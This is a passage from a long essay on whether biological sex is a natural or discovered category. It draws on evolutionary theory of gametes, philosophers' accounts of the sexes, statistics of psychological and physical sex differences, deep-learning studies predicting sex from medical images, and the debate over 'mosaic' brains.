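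Another refinement revived Kalmus's idea in a new form. When gametes are scarce in the water, many never meet a partner, so individual parents can benefit from making gametes that are easier to find or more numerous. In 2011 Lehtonen and Hanna Kokko combined this effect of scarcity with competition between gametes in a single model. Either factor can produce anisogamy, though competition is probably the stronger force unless gametes rarely compete.

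The theory is well supported as mathematics, but it describes events hundreds of millions of years ago that nobody can observe. Its strength is that many different assumptions lead to the same two strategies, with anything in between at a disadvantage. The gap between eggs and sperm is therefore unlike the boundary between blue and green, where the spectrum has no gap.

### From gametes to bodies and behaviour

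In 1948 the geneticist Angus Bateman argued that much follows from the difference between eggs and sperm. One male has enough sperm to fertilise all the eggs of many females. Males should therefore gain more than females from extra mates, and selection should make males eager and competitive and females choosy.

Bateman's explanation may well hold for the fruit flies he studied, but Franklin-Hall, in *The Animal Sexes as Historical Explanatory Kinds*, doubts that it can account for the pattern across animals. In many species the males lack the traits it predicts, so differences between gametes can produce those traits only under certain conditions.

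Her main objection applies even to species that fit the pattern. A female mandrill puts more resources into an egg than a male puts into a sperm, but the difference is trivial compared with the resources she puts into pregnancy and milk. If we could make the two gametes take equal resources to produce, there would be no reason for the mandrills' behaviour to change. So even where Bateman's prediction is correct, the present size of the gametes is often not the reason.

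In 1972, the year of Parker's model, Robert Trivers moved the focus from gametes to parental investment, which he defined as anything a parent does that helps one offspring survive at the expense of the parent's ability to invest in others. Suppose a population has 100 adults of each sex, and 90 of the females are pregnant or nursing at any time. The 100 males must then compete for the other 10 females. Where males do most of the caring, females should compete for them, as they do among northern jacanas, wading birds whose females have wing spurs for fighting.

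However, the theory doesn't predict which sex will invest more. Trivers suggested that a female has already invested more in her eggs and so has more to lose by abandoning them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle pointed out in 1976 that past investment is irrelevant, because selection favours whichever choice leads to more offspring from now on. In 2008, Kokko and Michael Jennions added that every offspring has one father and one mother, so with equal numbers of adults, the average male can't have more offspring than the average female. For example, if a male who deserts his young must compete with 99 others for 10 females, he might do better to stay unless he is unusually likely to win.

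The newer account that Franklin-Hall favours begins with gamete size in ancient animals and follows a series of steps, known as the sexual cascade. Each difference between the sexes makes the next one more likely:

1. Small gametes evolve to swim, while large ones stay still.
2. Fertilisation moves inside the body, and usually into the female's. She only has to hold back her eggs slightly, since the sperm can already swim to them. Moving eggs into a male would take several new adaptations.
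3. Males evolve organs for delivering sperm, and some females begin to carry embryos.
4. Pregnancy shifts the balance of investment towards females. Males also become less certain which young are theirs, which can make it less worthwhile for them to provide care.
5. Females become scarce as mates, and males compete for them.

Lineages can leave this cascade at any stage or never go through most of it. In many animals, fertilisation still happens in open water. In some species, females compete for males because males provide scarce resources. The cascade therefore predicts tendencies with exceptions, and researchers can test it by checking whether the exceptions occur where investment differs.

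Biologists may have projected human gender roles onto other animals. Charles Darwin wrote that females, with the rarest exceptions, are "coy", and researchers were slow to recognise that many females seek several mates and many males are choosy. Franklin-Hall takes this risk seriously but notes that even the critics most attentive to bias don't usually deny the broad trends. They more often object that the term "sex roles" bundles together traits that vary separately.

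### How reliable are the patterns?

Franklin-Hall cites *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom* (2016), by Tim Janicke and colleagues, for the broad trends that males more often compete for mates, while females are more often choosy and more often provide most of the care. Khalidi reports that biologists are divided over how widely such generalisations apply, but he thinks most of the evidence supports some of them across a wide variety of species.

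Males are generally the more decorated sex, but in some shorebirds the females have brighter plumage. A female blanket octopus weighs about 40,000 times as much as her mate, even though we might expect competition to make males bigger.

Weapons follow the expected pattern more closely. In a large number of species, from many branches of the animal kingdom, only the males have them. Franklin-Hall notes that females are known to be better armed in just a few species, including jacanas and some dung beetles whose females have larger horns.

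Organs for putting gametes into a mate almost always belong to males, although they have evolved many times from different parts of the body, including the fins of some fish and the sensory organs of spiders. *Neotrogla* is a famous exception. Pregnancy and organs that receive gametes are nearly as closely tied to females.

Parental care shows the weakest trend. In most animal species neither parent looks after the young. Where one does, it is more often the female, but care by the male alone is more common among bony fish than care by the female alone or by both. Khalidi notes that even biologists who doubt the broad generalisations recognise that typically only females care for the young in mammals, while both parents do in birds.

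The way embryos become female or male also has some features in common across species, although the initial trigger varies. The trigger may be a chromosome, the temperature or, in the green spoonworm, whether a larva settles near an adult female. But a family of genes called DM seems to take part in sexual development in all the major groups of animals, and helps to build or maintain male gonads in flatworms, fleas, chickens and mice.

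Gamete size therefore passes the first test of a discovered category, since it predicts traits that are not part of its definition, but it predicts far more within a species than across species. Anyone who knows peafowl can identify an adult male from his tail, while someone who knows only that an animal is brightly coloured or is guarding eggs can't be nearly as confident about its sex. An individual's sex comes much closer to satisfying the earlier theory's redundancy condition when we already know the species.

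### Are the sexes natural kinds?

Philosophers agree on most of this evidence but disagree about what it means. Khalidi argues that the sexes are natural kinds among animals because ovaries and testes belong to a chain of causes that leads to other differences between the sexes. These causes work through selection over many generations. For instance, males with better weapons fathered more offspring, and their sons inherited the weapons.

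He accepts that the generalisations have many exceptions, but he thinks we should expect them when several causes interact. If males become scarce, for example, they may have little need to compete. He adds that even if "female" and "male" turn out to be too broad, narrower categories such as "female bird" and "male mammal" could still be natural kinds.

Dupré (1986), in *Sex, Gender, and Essence*, accepts that the division between large and small gametes is extremely sharp by biological standards, but denies that it supports any significant laws about females or males in general. He argues that the size of a female's gametes doesn't cause her other sex-typical traits, because her genes produce both her eggs and her behaviour. Those genes can't be the essence of being female either, since no single gene or chromosome produces females across the animal kingdom. He draws the unusual conclusion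 that a division in nature can be real even though hardly anything useful follows from it.

Dupré also answers arguments from evolution. Even if selection pushes males of every species towards abandoning their mates, other pressures may outweigh it. A drake that stays with his mate has no hidden disposition to leave, and it would be absurd to say he has one just because his ancestors might have evolved it. The supposed pressure may help explain how a species evolved, but it doesn't describe its males.

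This is a good argument against inferring an individual animal's nature from its sex. Dupré's wider claim, that there is no reason to expect generalisations at such a broad level, has held up less well. The same kinds of difference have evolved separately in many lineages, and the cascade gives a reason to expect them. Dupré is right that the sexes are not natural kinds if a natural kind requires laws that hold for nearly all of its members, but Khalidi has the better case if tendencies are enough. That case is much stronger for reproductive organs than for parental care.

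The philosopher Aya Evron argues that the sexes are unnecessary even in models of sexual selection. She proposes replacing them with a framework of "reproductive dimorphism", which she thinks fits the explanations better. This is appealing in cases like the jacanas, where we can predict which parent will compete from which one invests more, without asking which makes the eggs. But it doesn't explain why heavy investment and large gametes so often go together. The cascade is meant to explain this, and it depends on gamete size, at least at the beginning.

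### Sex as a matter of history

Franklin-Hall accepts Dupré's point that gamete size doesn't directly produce an animal's other traits, and looks for an explanation in ancestry. She traces animal sexes to a population of coral-like organisms that lived about 700 million years ago and already had two sizes of gamete. The two kinds of individual developed differently, and both ways of developing have persisted, with many changes. On her account, an animal is male if his reproductive traits come from a modified version of the process that made the earliest small-gamete producers. A rhinoceros beetle with horns and a titi monkey carrying a baby on his back are both male for this reason, although they have little else in common.

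Franklin-Hall's account can classify an animal as female even if a fault affecting only egg production leaves her without eggs, since the rest of her development followed the female path. An animal whose development was truly intermediate would be neither female nor male. Franklin-Hall also considers the fruit fly *Drosophila bifurca*, whose sperm are six centimetres long. Its eggs are still heavier, so the standard definition classifies the flies correctly. If the sperm evolved to outweigh the eggs, she expects that biologists would still call the sperm-producing flies male, though she admits that nobody has asked them.

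This explains why very different males belong together, but it still relies on gamete size to determine which of the first animals were male. Franklin-Hall calls the sexes explanatory kinds and leaves open whether they are also natural kinds. On her earlier theory, a natural kind must serve inquirers with a wide range of aims. The sexes help someone who wants to explain broad trends across animals, but might be of little use to someone interested only in what makes each species unusual.

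Griffiths bases his account on reproductive strategies rather than ancestry. He defines a sex as a stage of life in which an organism's body carries out one of the strategies for reproducing with large or small gametes. On this view, we call a crocodile hatchling male as a prediction of what he will become, and a worker honeybee female because her way of life evolved from that of egg-laying ancestors, even though she normally leaves reproduction to the queen. Beyond these different reasons for using the word, Griffiths thinks there is often no fact about whether an animal is "really" female. Whether his approach suits individual humans is a separate question.

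### Ruffs, gropers and flowering plants

The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male. Independent males are large, grow elaborate plumage and defend small territories where they display to females. Satellite males have display feathers of a different colour and defend no territory. The third kind, called faeders, are smaller and look like females, but have especially large testes. Clustering ruffs by plumage would group faeders with the females, while clustering them by gametes would group faeders with the other males.

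Khalidi treats additional forms like these as subdivisions of female and male, just as a genus can contain several species. Griffiths calls them three ways of carrying out one strategy. *Are There Two Sexes?* (2025) argues that there are two if "sex" refers to reproduction by two sizes of gamete, but often not if it refers to the forms found within a species. Both answers can be correct for the same species, as with the ruff, which has two kinds of gamete but more than two kinds of body.

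The eastern blue groper, an Australian reef fish, matures as a brown female when it is 20 to 30 centimetres long. At about 50 centimetres it turns blue and becomes male, since only a large male can hold a territory. Most limpets change from male to female, because a small limpet has the resources to produce sperm but not eggs. Khalidi argues that sex can still be a natural kind in such species, because members of a natural kind don't have to belong to it for life. A radioactive atom can decay into a different element, and the elements are still considered real.

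Griffiths considers sex change the clearest evidence that sex belongs to a stage of life. A groper halfway through the change produces neither eggs nor sperm. He says it has no sex at that point, rather than being half female and half male. A mixture of visible traits doesn't create an intermediate reproductive strategy.

About 5% of animal species are normally hermaphroditic, including banana slugs, which can fertilise themselves if they find no partner. Parker counts an animal that makes eggs and sperm at the same time as both female and male. Khalidi thinks it may be more plausible that it is neither, and Griffiths describes a mixed strategy that combines the two sexes in one animal. All three agree about which gametes the slug makes but draw the boundaries of the categories differently, and none of their choices adds a third kind of gamete.

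The disagreement over plants is more serious. Khalidi excludes them because most individual plants make both kinds of gamete, and even plants with separate sexes can't move around to compete for mates or guard their young. A female willow has little in common with a female wolf besides gamete size. Griffiths includes plants because the same trade-off between the number of gametes and the provisions in each explains why plants have two kinds. Franklin-Hall defines only the animal sexes, though she would group them with sexes that evolved separately if the same cascade could follow. Mobility is one of her conditions for that cascade, and most plants don't meet it.

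## How much does a person's sex predict beyond the traits used to assign it?

When a baby is born, a doctor or midwife usually records its sex after looking at its genitals. From that record alone, we can predict some things about the adult fairly well, such as height, and others hardly at all, such as vocabulary. To compare traits that have different units, psychologists use the standardised difference:

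d = (men's average − women's average) ÷ standard deviation within each sex

The standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average for their sex. A d of 1 means the average man scores one standard deviation higher than the average woman, and a negative d means the average woman scores higher.

If a trait follows a bell curve of the same width in each sex, d also determines how much the curves overlap and how often we could correctly guess a person's sex from the trait. The best rule is to guess the sex whose average is closer. Height has a d of 1.63, so the midpoint between the averages is 0.815 standard deviations from each. About 79% of men are taller than the midpoint and 79% of women are shorter, so the guess is right about 79% of the time.

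In the table below, the value for height comes from Del Giudice's *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (2022) and the value for interests from *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* (Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing, 2012). The others come from Janet Shibley Hyde's *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (2005). The last two columns follow from d.

| Trait | Higher average | Size of d | Overlap | Correct guesses |
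|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing speed, ages 3 to 20 | Males | 2.18 | 28% | 86% |
| Adult height | Men | 1.63 | 42% | 79% |
| Interest in things rather than people | Men | 1.2 | 55% | 73% |
| Tender-mindedness | Women | 0.91 | 65% | 68% |
| Rotating shapes in the mind | Men | 0.56 | 78% | 61% |
| Assertiveness | Men | 0.51 | 80% | 60% |
| Self-esteem | Men | 0.21 | 92% | 54% |
| Vocabulary | Almost equal | 0.02 | 99% | 50% |

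Published overlaps can differ for the same d because there are two ways to calculate them. For a d of 0.2, *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*, a W. W. Norton textbook guide, gives 92%, the share of each curve that lies under the other. Hyde gives 85% because she divides the shared area by the total area the two curves cover. The table uses the textbook's method.

### Strength, bones and disease

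The gap in throwing is widest after puberty, when males gain more muscle and bone. Grip strength has a d of only 0.66 in Hyde's review, but those studies also covered ages 3 to 20. The gap is much wider among adults. In 2007 Dieter Leyk and colleagues tested more than 2,000 people aged 20 to 25 and found an average grip of 541 newtons for men and 329 for women. About 90% of the women had a weaker grip than 95% of the men.

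Forensic anthropologists identify the sex of a skeleton mainly from the pelvis. In 1969 T. W. Phenice described three features of the pubic bone that let him sort about 96% of a collection of adult skeletons correctly, though others have not always done as well with his method. Nobody assigns a newborn's sex by its pelvis, so sex does predict a trait beyond those used to assign it. But that trait is fairly closely related to the reproductive traits that define the sexes, because a woman's pelvis has to let a baby through.

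Sex also affects the risk of many diseases. A trait can be good evidence of a person's sex even when sex is a poor predictor of the trait. Lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, affects roughly nine women for every man, so someone with lupus is about 90% likely to be a woman. But knowing someone's sex doesn't tell us whether they will develop lupus, because the disease is rare in both sexes.

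Red-green colour blindness affects about 8% of men of northern European descent and about 0.5% of women, a difference geneticists can explain almost exactly. The genes responsible are on the X chromosome. Most men have only one X, so a single faulty copy is enough, while most women would need two. The chance of inheriting two is about 8% of 8%, or 0.6%.

### The gender similarities hypothesis

Hyde argued that females and males are similar on most, but not all, psychological variables. Her evidence was 46 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of the same question. Of the 124 differences she could classify, 30% had a d of 0.10 or less, another 48% were between 0.11 and 0.35, and only 2% were above 1. Most of the differences were small even though most of the meta-analyses covered subjects where people expected differences, such as mathematics, verbal ability and aggression.

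She also found that some differences depend on the setting. The gap between women and men in how readily they helped others had a d of 0.74 when other people were watching and 0.02 when nobody was. The gap in smiling was 0.46 when people knew someone was observing them and 0.19 when they didn't.

One reply is that the result depends on which variables go on the list. *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men* (Eagly and Revelle, 2022) compares two later reviews. Ethan Zell and colleagues used 106 meta-analyses and found an average d of 0.21. John Archer added surveys of sexuality and mate choice, along with crime statistics, and found an average of 0.43. His largest difference, 2.54, was for killing someone of the same sex. There is no complete list of psychological variables, so nobody can say what share of them differ by a given amount.

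Broad traits can also hide sex differences in narrower ones. Extraversion includes warmth, which is higher in women on average, and dominance, which is higher in men. These differences partly cancel out, so the sexes look more alike on extraversion than on either part of it.

Del Giudice objects to calling a difference small just because its d is below some fixed number. A difference in averages produces a greater imbalance at the extremes. If men average higher and d is 0.5, about 6.7% of men but only 2.3% of women score more than two standard deviations above the women's average, which is nearly three men for every woman. This helps explain how a moderate average difference in aggression could accompany a very large difference in homicide.

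Hyde's point about single traits still holds despite these replies. We would guess a person's sex correctly only 54% of the time from a trait with a d of 0.21. Looking at many traits together poses a more serious challenge.

### How small differences add up

Facial traits can predict sex better together than separately. Women and men differ on average in mouth width, forehead height and eye size, but most of these differences have a d below 1. Del Giudice reports that people nevertheless identify sex from photographs of faces with more than 95% accuracy.

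The usual measure for several traits is Mahalanobis distance, or D. It is the gap between the sexes' average points in a space with one dimension for each trait, adjusted for the way the traits vary together within each sex. Eagly and Revelle compare this with measuring the distance from Chicago to Miami, where we would use the straight line and not the average of the north–south and east–west distances. If k traits all have the same d and the same correlation r with one another within each sex, and all the differences run in the same direction, then:

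D² = k × d² ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

We can convert D into an accuracy in the same way as we convert d. The table shows the result when d is 0.5 for every trait.

| Number of traits | Correlation within each sex | D | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.5 | 60% |
| 16 | 0 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 68% |

Sixteen uncorrelated traits provide much more information than one, because each adds new evidence. Correlated traits provide partly overlapping information, so even a thousand of them are hardly more informative than sixteen.

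Correlations can also increase D when they go in the opposite direction to the differences between the sexes. Eagly and Revelle reanalysed a survey in which 576 Austrians rated how often they did things such as ironing, repairing a car or hugging a friend. Women scored higher on a scale of feminine behaviours (d = −1.82) and men on a scale of masculine ones (d = 1.24). Within each sex, people who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the other (r = 0.45). The difference between a person's two scores therefore predicted their sex better than either score alone. D was 2.90, but would have been about 2.2 if the scales had been uncorrelated. However, the survey's designers chose behaviours that people considered typical of women or men, so the results don't show how much the sexes differ in behaviour generally.

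A large D doesn't always mean that the data will show two distinct peaks. Two groups of equal size on bell curves of the same width produce two peaks only if D is more than 2, meaning that their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its average and upwards further out. If the averages are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the halfway point, so their sum has a single peak there. If they are further apart, both curves bend upwards at that point, so their sum has a valley there.

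Height, with a d of 1.63, should therefore have one peak when we plot women and men together. The 16 uncorrelated traits are exactly on the threshold for two peaks. Faces, with a D of about 3.2, should show two clear peaks, but only along the line that best separates the sexes. A clustering program without sex labels would have to find that line itself, and might pick out differences in age or ancestry instead.

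### Fifteen personality traits at once

In 2012 Del Giudice and colleagues calculated D for the answers of 10,261 American adults to a personality questionnaire with 15 scales. They found a D of 1.49 for the scores themselves. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, and the errors widen both curves and make the sexes look more alike. They therefore used a statistical model to estimate the latent traits behind the scores, which raised D to 2.71. They concluded that psychologists should reject the idea that women and men have only slightly different personalities.

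They reported an overlap of 10% using Hyde's method, but the textbook's method gives 18%. More importantly, the result depends heavily on a scale called Sensitivity, which distinguishes sentimental, tender-minded people from unsentimental, practical ones.

| Traits | Gap (d or D) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity score alone | 1.34 | 75% |
| All 15 scores | 1.49 | 77% |
| Sensitivity alone, as a latent variable | 2.29 | 87% |
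| All 15, as latent variables | 2.71 | 91% |
| The 14 without Sensitivity, as latent variables | 1.71 | 80% |

Del Giudice and colleagues pointed out that D is still 1.71 without Sensitivity, but once we know a person's Sensitivity score, the other 14 scores improve the guess by only about two percentage points. In 2022 Del Giudice acknowledged that a few traits probably account for most of the difference. He calculated that the 15 traits' contributions are as uneven as they would be if two or three traits accounted for all of the difference.

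The size of D also depends on how researchers correct for error. The standard correction for an unreliable questionnaire would raise the gap in Sensitivity from 1.34 to about 1.5, far below the model's 2.29. For all 15 scales, the standard correction gives a D of 1.72, compared with the model's 2.71. The threshold for two peaks lies between these values, so the same answers can look like one broad group or two distinct ones, depending on the correction. Among later personality studies, Del Giudice lists a D of 2.10 and averages of 1.12 and 1.24 that were not corrected for error.

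Critics such as Hyde object that researchers can inflate D by adding irrelevant variables, and that the line separating the sexes has no clear meaning. In a small sample, chance differences alone can make D large. With 50 traits and 100 people of each sex, D would typically be about 1.2 even if the sexes did not differ on any of them. This isn't a problem for the 2012 study, which had about 5,000 people of each sex and only 15 traits. Del Giudice agrees that D is meaningful only for a coherent set of traits chosen for good theoretical reasons.

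Replication Index's *Making Mountains Out of Molehills* (2025) raises a different objection to D: there is no scientific reason to predict sex from personality, since we can observe sex directly, and the share of variation in each trait that sex explains is more important. For groups of equal size, that share is d² ÷ (d² + 4), which is about 40% for height but only 6% for a trait with a d of 0.5. The 16 uncorrelated traits in the example together predict a person's sex correctly 84% of the time, but sex explains only 6% of the variation in each.

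This is a good reason not to use D to predict what a particular woman or man is like, but D is still useful for finding out whether the sexes form separate clusters. In a large sample, the D between people born on even-numbered days and people born on odd-numbered days would be close to zero, however many traits we measured, so Replication Index goes too far in suggesting that any two groups can be told apart with enough predictors.

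Sex is not the only category with a large D. The psychologist Jamie Ward (2023), in *When small effect sizes become huge*, found that people with synaesthesia, who may, for example, see colours when they read letters, also differ from other people in many small ways that add up to a very large difference. A large D is evidence that a category carries information about many traits, or a great deal about a few, but it doesn't show that those traits have a single cause.

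### What causes the differences?

A category can predict a trait without directly causing it, as marriage does. Researchers best understand the causes of physical differences between the sexes. Boys usually begin their growth spurt later than girls and so grow for longer, and higher testosterone after puberty gives men more muscle.

The causes of psychological differences are much more disputed. Evolutionary psychologists expect differences mainly where women and men have long faced different problems, especially in finding mates and raising children. Wood and Eagly (2012) argue that the immediate cause is the division of labour, which depends partly on a society's culture, economy and environment, and partly on women's role in reproduction and men's greater size and strength. On their account, people develop the skills and habits that suit the work their society expects of them.

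Differences between women and men in personality questionnaires tend to be larger in more equal societies, whereas we might expect them to be smaller if social roles were the main cause. But Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that this pattern may partly come from how people fill in the questionnaires. If people in a traditional society compare themselves only with others of their own sex, their answers won't show the average difference between the sexes. The pattern therefore doesn't show which theory is right.

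Surveys also tend to rely on participants to report their own sex or gender. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* makes this clear in its title, but many studies label the same kind of answer "sex". Such data can't separate the effects of a person's body from the effects of being treated as a woman or a man.

Wood and Eagly's theory still gives biological sex a causal role, since bodies influence which work each sex does. But it implies that psychological differences should change as that work changes. If they are right, a psychological difference found in one society may not exist in another, whereas the difference in muscle should exist almost everywhere. So even without a settled theory, we have more reason to expect the physical predictions than the psychological ones to hold for people nobody has studied.

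### Reading sex from eyes, hearts and hands

Some of the best evidence that sex predicts unexpected traits came from research on heart disease. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to estimate risk factors for the disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network could also identify a person's sex, although few researchers had looked for differences between women's and men's retinas.

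The network's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen woman and man correctly. This differs from accuracy, the share of individuals it classifies correctly, which would be about 91% if the network's scores follow bell curves. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* loosely describes the AUC as being right about 97% of individuals.

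Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Further studies confirmed that sex can be predicted from retinas, but less reliably. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network using software that lets doctors do so without writing code. The network was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health database, but only 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used images from a mixed group of eye patients and got an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

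The fall in accuracy on outside photographs suggests that networks may partly rely on features of a particular collection. For example, if one clinic treated more men and used a different camera, a network could learn to predict sex by recognising the camera. A network's measured accuracy can also be too high if researchers test it on people whose photographs were used to train it. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) had 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore, or about 17 each. With such a collection, researchers have to use each person's photographs either all for training or all for testing.

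A network may also predict one trait indirectly, through another. Poplin's team could predict age from the same photographs, so if the men in a collection were older than the women, the network could use age as a clue to sex. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) examined the converse problem. They tried to predict measurements such as hormone levels and blood pressure from retinal images of 3,000 people in Qatar, and studied how much the results depended on age and sex. A network that could distinguish women from men would seem to estimate testosterone quite well, even if it detected nothing about the hormone itself.

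To find out what the networks use, researchers have mapped the parts of the image that most affect the networks' answers. Korot and colleagues' network relied partly on the fovea, the small pit that gives us our sharpest vision, while Munk and colleagues' results suggested that the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was important. Other researchers have measured known features directly. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in young adults, where women's retinas reflected more green and blue light than men's and their optic discs were more oval. Predicting sex from these and similar features gave an AUC of 0.78. Anatomical differences therefore explain part of the networks' success, but nobody has fully explained the rest.

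Other parts of the body give similar results. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues trained a network on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from almost 500,000 patients. It identified the sex of new patients with 90.4% accuracy. Some of this accuracy may come from breast tissue or chest size, which affect the signal that reaches the electrodes, rather than from the heart itself. Chest X-rays are a poor test because breast tissue is often visible on them.

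Hand X-rays avoid that problem. Also in 2019, Sehyo Yune and colleagues reported a network that correctly identified sex in 95.9% of 1,531 hand and wrist X-rays. Two radiologists got 58% and 46% right, close to chance, and still couldn't see a pattern when the researchers showed them the areas the network had used.

All these networks were trained on labelled images, so they didn't find the two groups without help. But the differences they detected were in the images, because a network trained on random labels would have been right only half the time when tested on new images.

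### Is sex a natural latent?

To be a natural latent over the parts of a person's body, sex would have to account for everything the parts have in common (mediation) and be identifiable from any one part (redundancy). Wentworth and Lorell don't apply these conditions to sex, so the application of their theorem that follows is not a published result.

Sex alone clearly fails the mediation condition, as the earlier example of height and foot length suggests. For two traits on bell curves with a correlation of r within each sex, the information they still share once we know a person's sex is:

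shared information = −½ × log₂(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.7 between two traits leaves about 0.49 bits of shared information. The lengths of a person's left and right hands are more closely correlated, and a correlation of 0.95 would leave about 1.7 bits. Sex could not account for all 1.7 bits, because a variable with two values carries at most one bit.

Psychological traits are also correlated within each sex, so sex doesn't fully mediate between them. In Del Giudice and colleagues' data, emotional stability and apprehension had a correlation of −0.52 among women and −0.61 among men. In the Austrian survey, the masculine and feminine scales had a correlation of only −0.08 across the whole sample, compared with 0.45 within each sex. One scale therefore predicted the other better when a person's sex was known, whereas mediation would have made it a worse predictor.

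Redundancy is much stronger, at least for the main markers of sex. Suppose chromosomes and reproductive anatomy each identify a person's sex 99.9% of the time. Each then leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty. Del Giudice estimates that chromosomes and anatomy conflict, or anatomy is ambiguous, in fewer than 0.02% of people, which would make the accuracy higher still. Others count many more conditions and get figures of up to 2%. At 98% accuracy, the uncertainty is at most 0.14 bits.

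Suppose that Bob, from the earlier example of two agents, has concepts that fully explain the connections between these two parts. Perhaps he has no word for sex and thinks only about a detailed course of development that also covers body size and age. The theorem implies that his concepts must still determine sex, leaving at most twice 0.011 bits, or about 0.02 bits, of uncertainty. Someone who knew everything his concepts contain would be wrong about the sex of at most about 1% of people. Every complete explanation of why the parts of a body go together therefore has to include sex, though sex alone is not a complete explanation.

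A sceptic could object that the redundancy test is too easy to pass. Almost any tissue sample contains a person's DNA, which reveals their blood group as well as their sex chromosomes, so blood group would pass too. But hardly anyone thinks blood group divides people into fundamental kinds. This is a good objection to using DNA as one of the parts, but it is less convincing for anatomy, since nobody can tell a person's blood group from an X-ray of the hand.

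If we leave out DNA and the reproductive organs, the result is much weaker.

| What we observe | Correct guesses | Most uncertainty about sex that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A part that is 99.9% reliable | 99.9% | 0.011 bits |
| X-ray of the hand and wrist | 95.9% | 0.25 bits |
| Photograph of the face | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| Electrocardiogram | 90.4% | 0.46 bits |
| Height | 79% | 0.74 bits |

If Bob explained only the connection between hand X-rays and electrocardiograms, the theorem would allow him up to 0.92 bits of uncertainty about sex (twice 0.46), close to the full bit he would have if he knew nothing. Larger batches of traits could lower this limit. An accuracy of 99.9% corresponds to a D of about 6.2, so a batch would need roughly four sets of traits, each as revealing as the face and unrelated to the others within each sex.

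The other latent variable distinguished earlier, what women have in common, comes much closer to meeting both conditions. If we draw two random samples of 1,000 women from the same population, either sample gives women's average height in that population to within about two millimetres, and does nearly as well for other common traits, so redundancy holds approximately. Once we know the averages and how the traits vary together, one sample reveals almost nothing more about the other, which satisfies mediation. But this variable describes only the population sampled. If Wood and Eagly are right, its psychological part could look quite different in a society where women and men divide work differently.

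## Are there male and female types of brain?

The brain is a hard case for anyone who regards sex as a discovered category. Computer programs can usually predict a person's sex from a brain scan, yet many researchers deny that there are two types of brain. The researchers can be right even though the predictions are usually accurate, because a program can learn to predict a label even when the things it sorts don't fall into types.

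Every woman has a female brain in the trivial sense that it is part of a female body. The dispute is over the stronger claim that brains, like genitals, have one form typical of women and another typical of men.

### The brain as a mosaic

In *Sex beyond the genitalia*, Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015) analysed magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of more than 1,400 brains from four collections. They argued that male and female types of brain exist only if the sexes overlap very little on the features that differ between them, and each brain is internally consistent, with all of these features in the female form or all in the male form.

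Joel had reasons to doubt that brains would be consistent. Animal experiments suggest that sex affects different parts of the brain separately, and that its effects change with circumstances. *Recommendations for sex/gender neuroimaging research* notes that even brief stress can change a feature of an animal's brain from the form more common in females to the form more common in males. If stress does this in only some regions, the brain ends up with a mixture of the two forms.

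The first collection came from 169 women and 112 men. Joel and colleagues measured the volume of grey matter in 116 regions and kept the ten where the sexes differed most, with a d between 0.70 and 0.84. For each region, they defined the "male end" as the range covered by the third of men with the most male-typical volumes. They defined the "female end" in the same way from the women, and called everything in between intermediate. About 10% of the women's regions fell at the male end.

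A brain counted as internally consistent if all ten regions fell in the same zone, and as "substantially variable" if at least one region was at the male end and at least one at the female end. Only 6% of the brains were consistent, while 35% were variable. The other 59% combined intermediate regions with regions from one end only. The pattern was similar in the other collections and when the researchers widened or narrowed the end zones.

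### Does the test ask too much?

The psychologist Marco Del Giudice, with Lippa and other colleagues, argued in *Joel et al.'s method systematically fails to detect large, consistent sex differences* (2016) that the method fails even on facial measurements that separate primate species, which everyone agrees are distinct. In an earlier version of their critique, only 1.1–5.1% of the animals had internally consistent faces.

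Low figures like these follow from the definition, which puts only a third of each species in its own end zone for any one feature. If ten features vary independently, an animal has a 1 in 59,049 chance of falling in its species' end zone on all ten, however different the two species are.

Joel (2015), in *Response to “Mosaic Brains?”*, answered that what matters is whether consistent individuals outnumber variable ones, not the share of consistent individuals alone. None of the primates had a variable face, so her method correctly treats the species as two populations.

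| Measurements | Consistent | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Grey matter, first collection | 6% | 35% |
| Grey matter, second collection | 5.3% | 39% |
| Thickness of the brain's outer layer | 10.5% | 24% |
| Strength of connections between regions | 0.7% | 48% |
| Ten activities chosen as typical of one sex | 1.2% | 55% |
| Faces of different primate species | 1.1–5.1% | 0% |

Joel's reply deals with the primates, but her test has another weakness. Adding traits can make two groups easier to tell apart but more likely to fail the test. Consider the invented groups A and B from the start, where each trait occurs in 90% of one group and 10% of the other. With three traits, 73% of people have all their traits in the form typical of one group, and 27% have a mixture. With ten traits, only 35% are consistent and 65% have a mixture, so by her test there would no longer be two types. Yet a person's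 group could be identified from the ten traits 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% from three.

The result also depends on how strongly the features correlate within each sex. In Del Giudice and colleagues' simulations, consistent profiles outnumbered variable ones only when these correlations exceeded about 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the size of the sex differences. Joel took this as support for her view, reasoning that only very high correlations or very large differences would produce two types. In a 2021 comment, *Binary thinking about the sex binary*, Del Giudice replied that consistency is a matter of degree and that Joel had turned it into a yes-or-no question.

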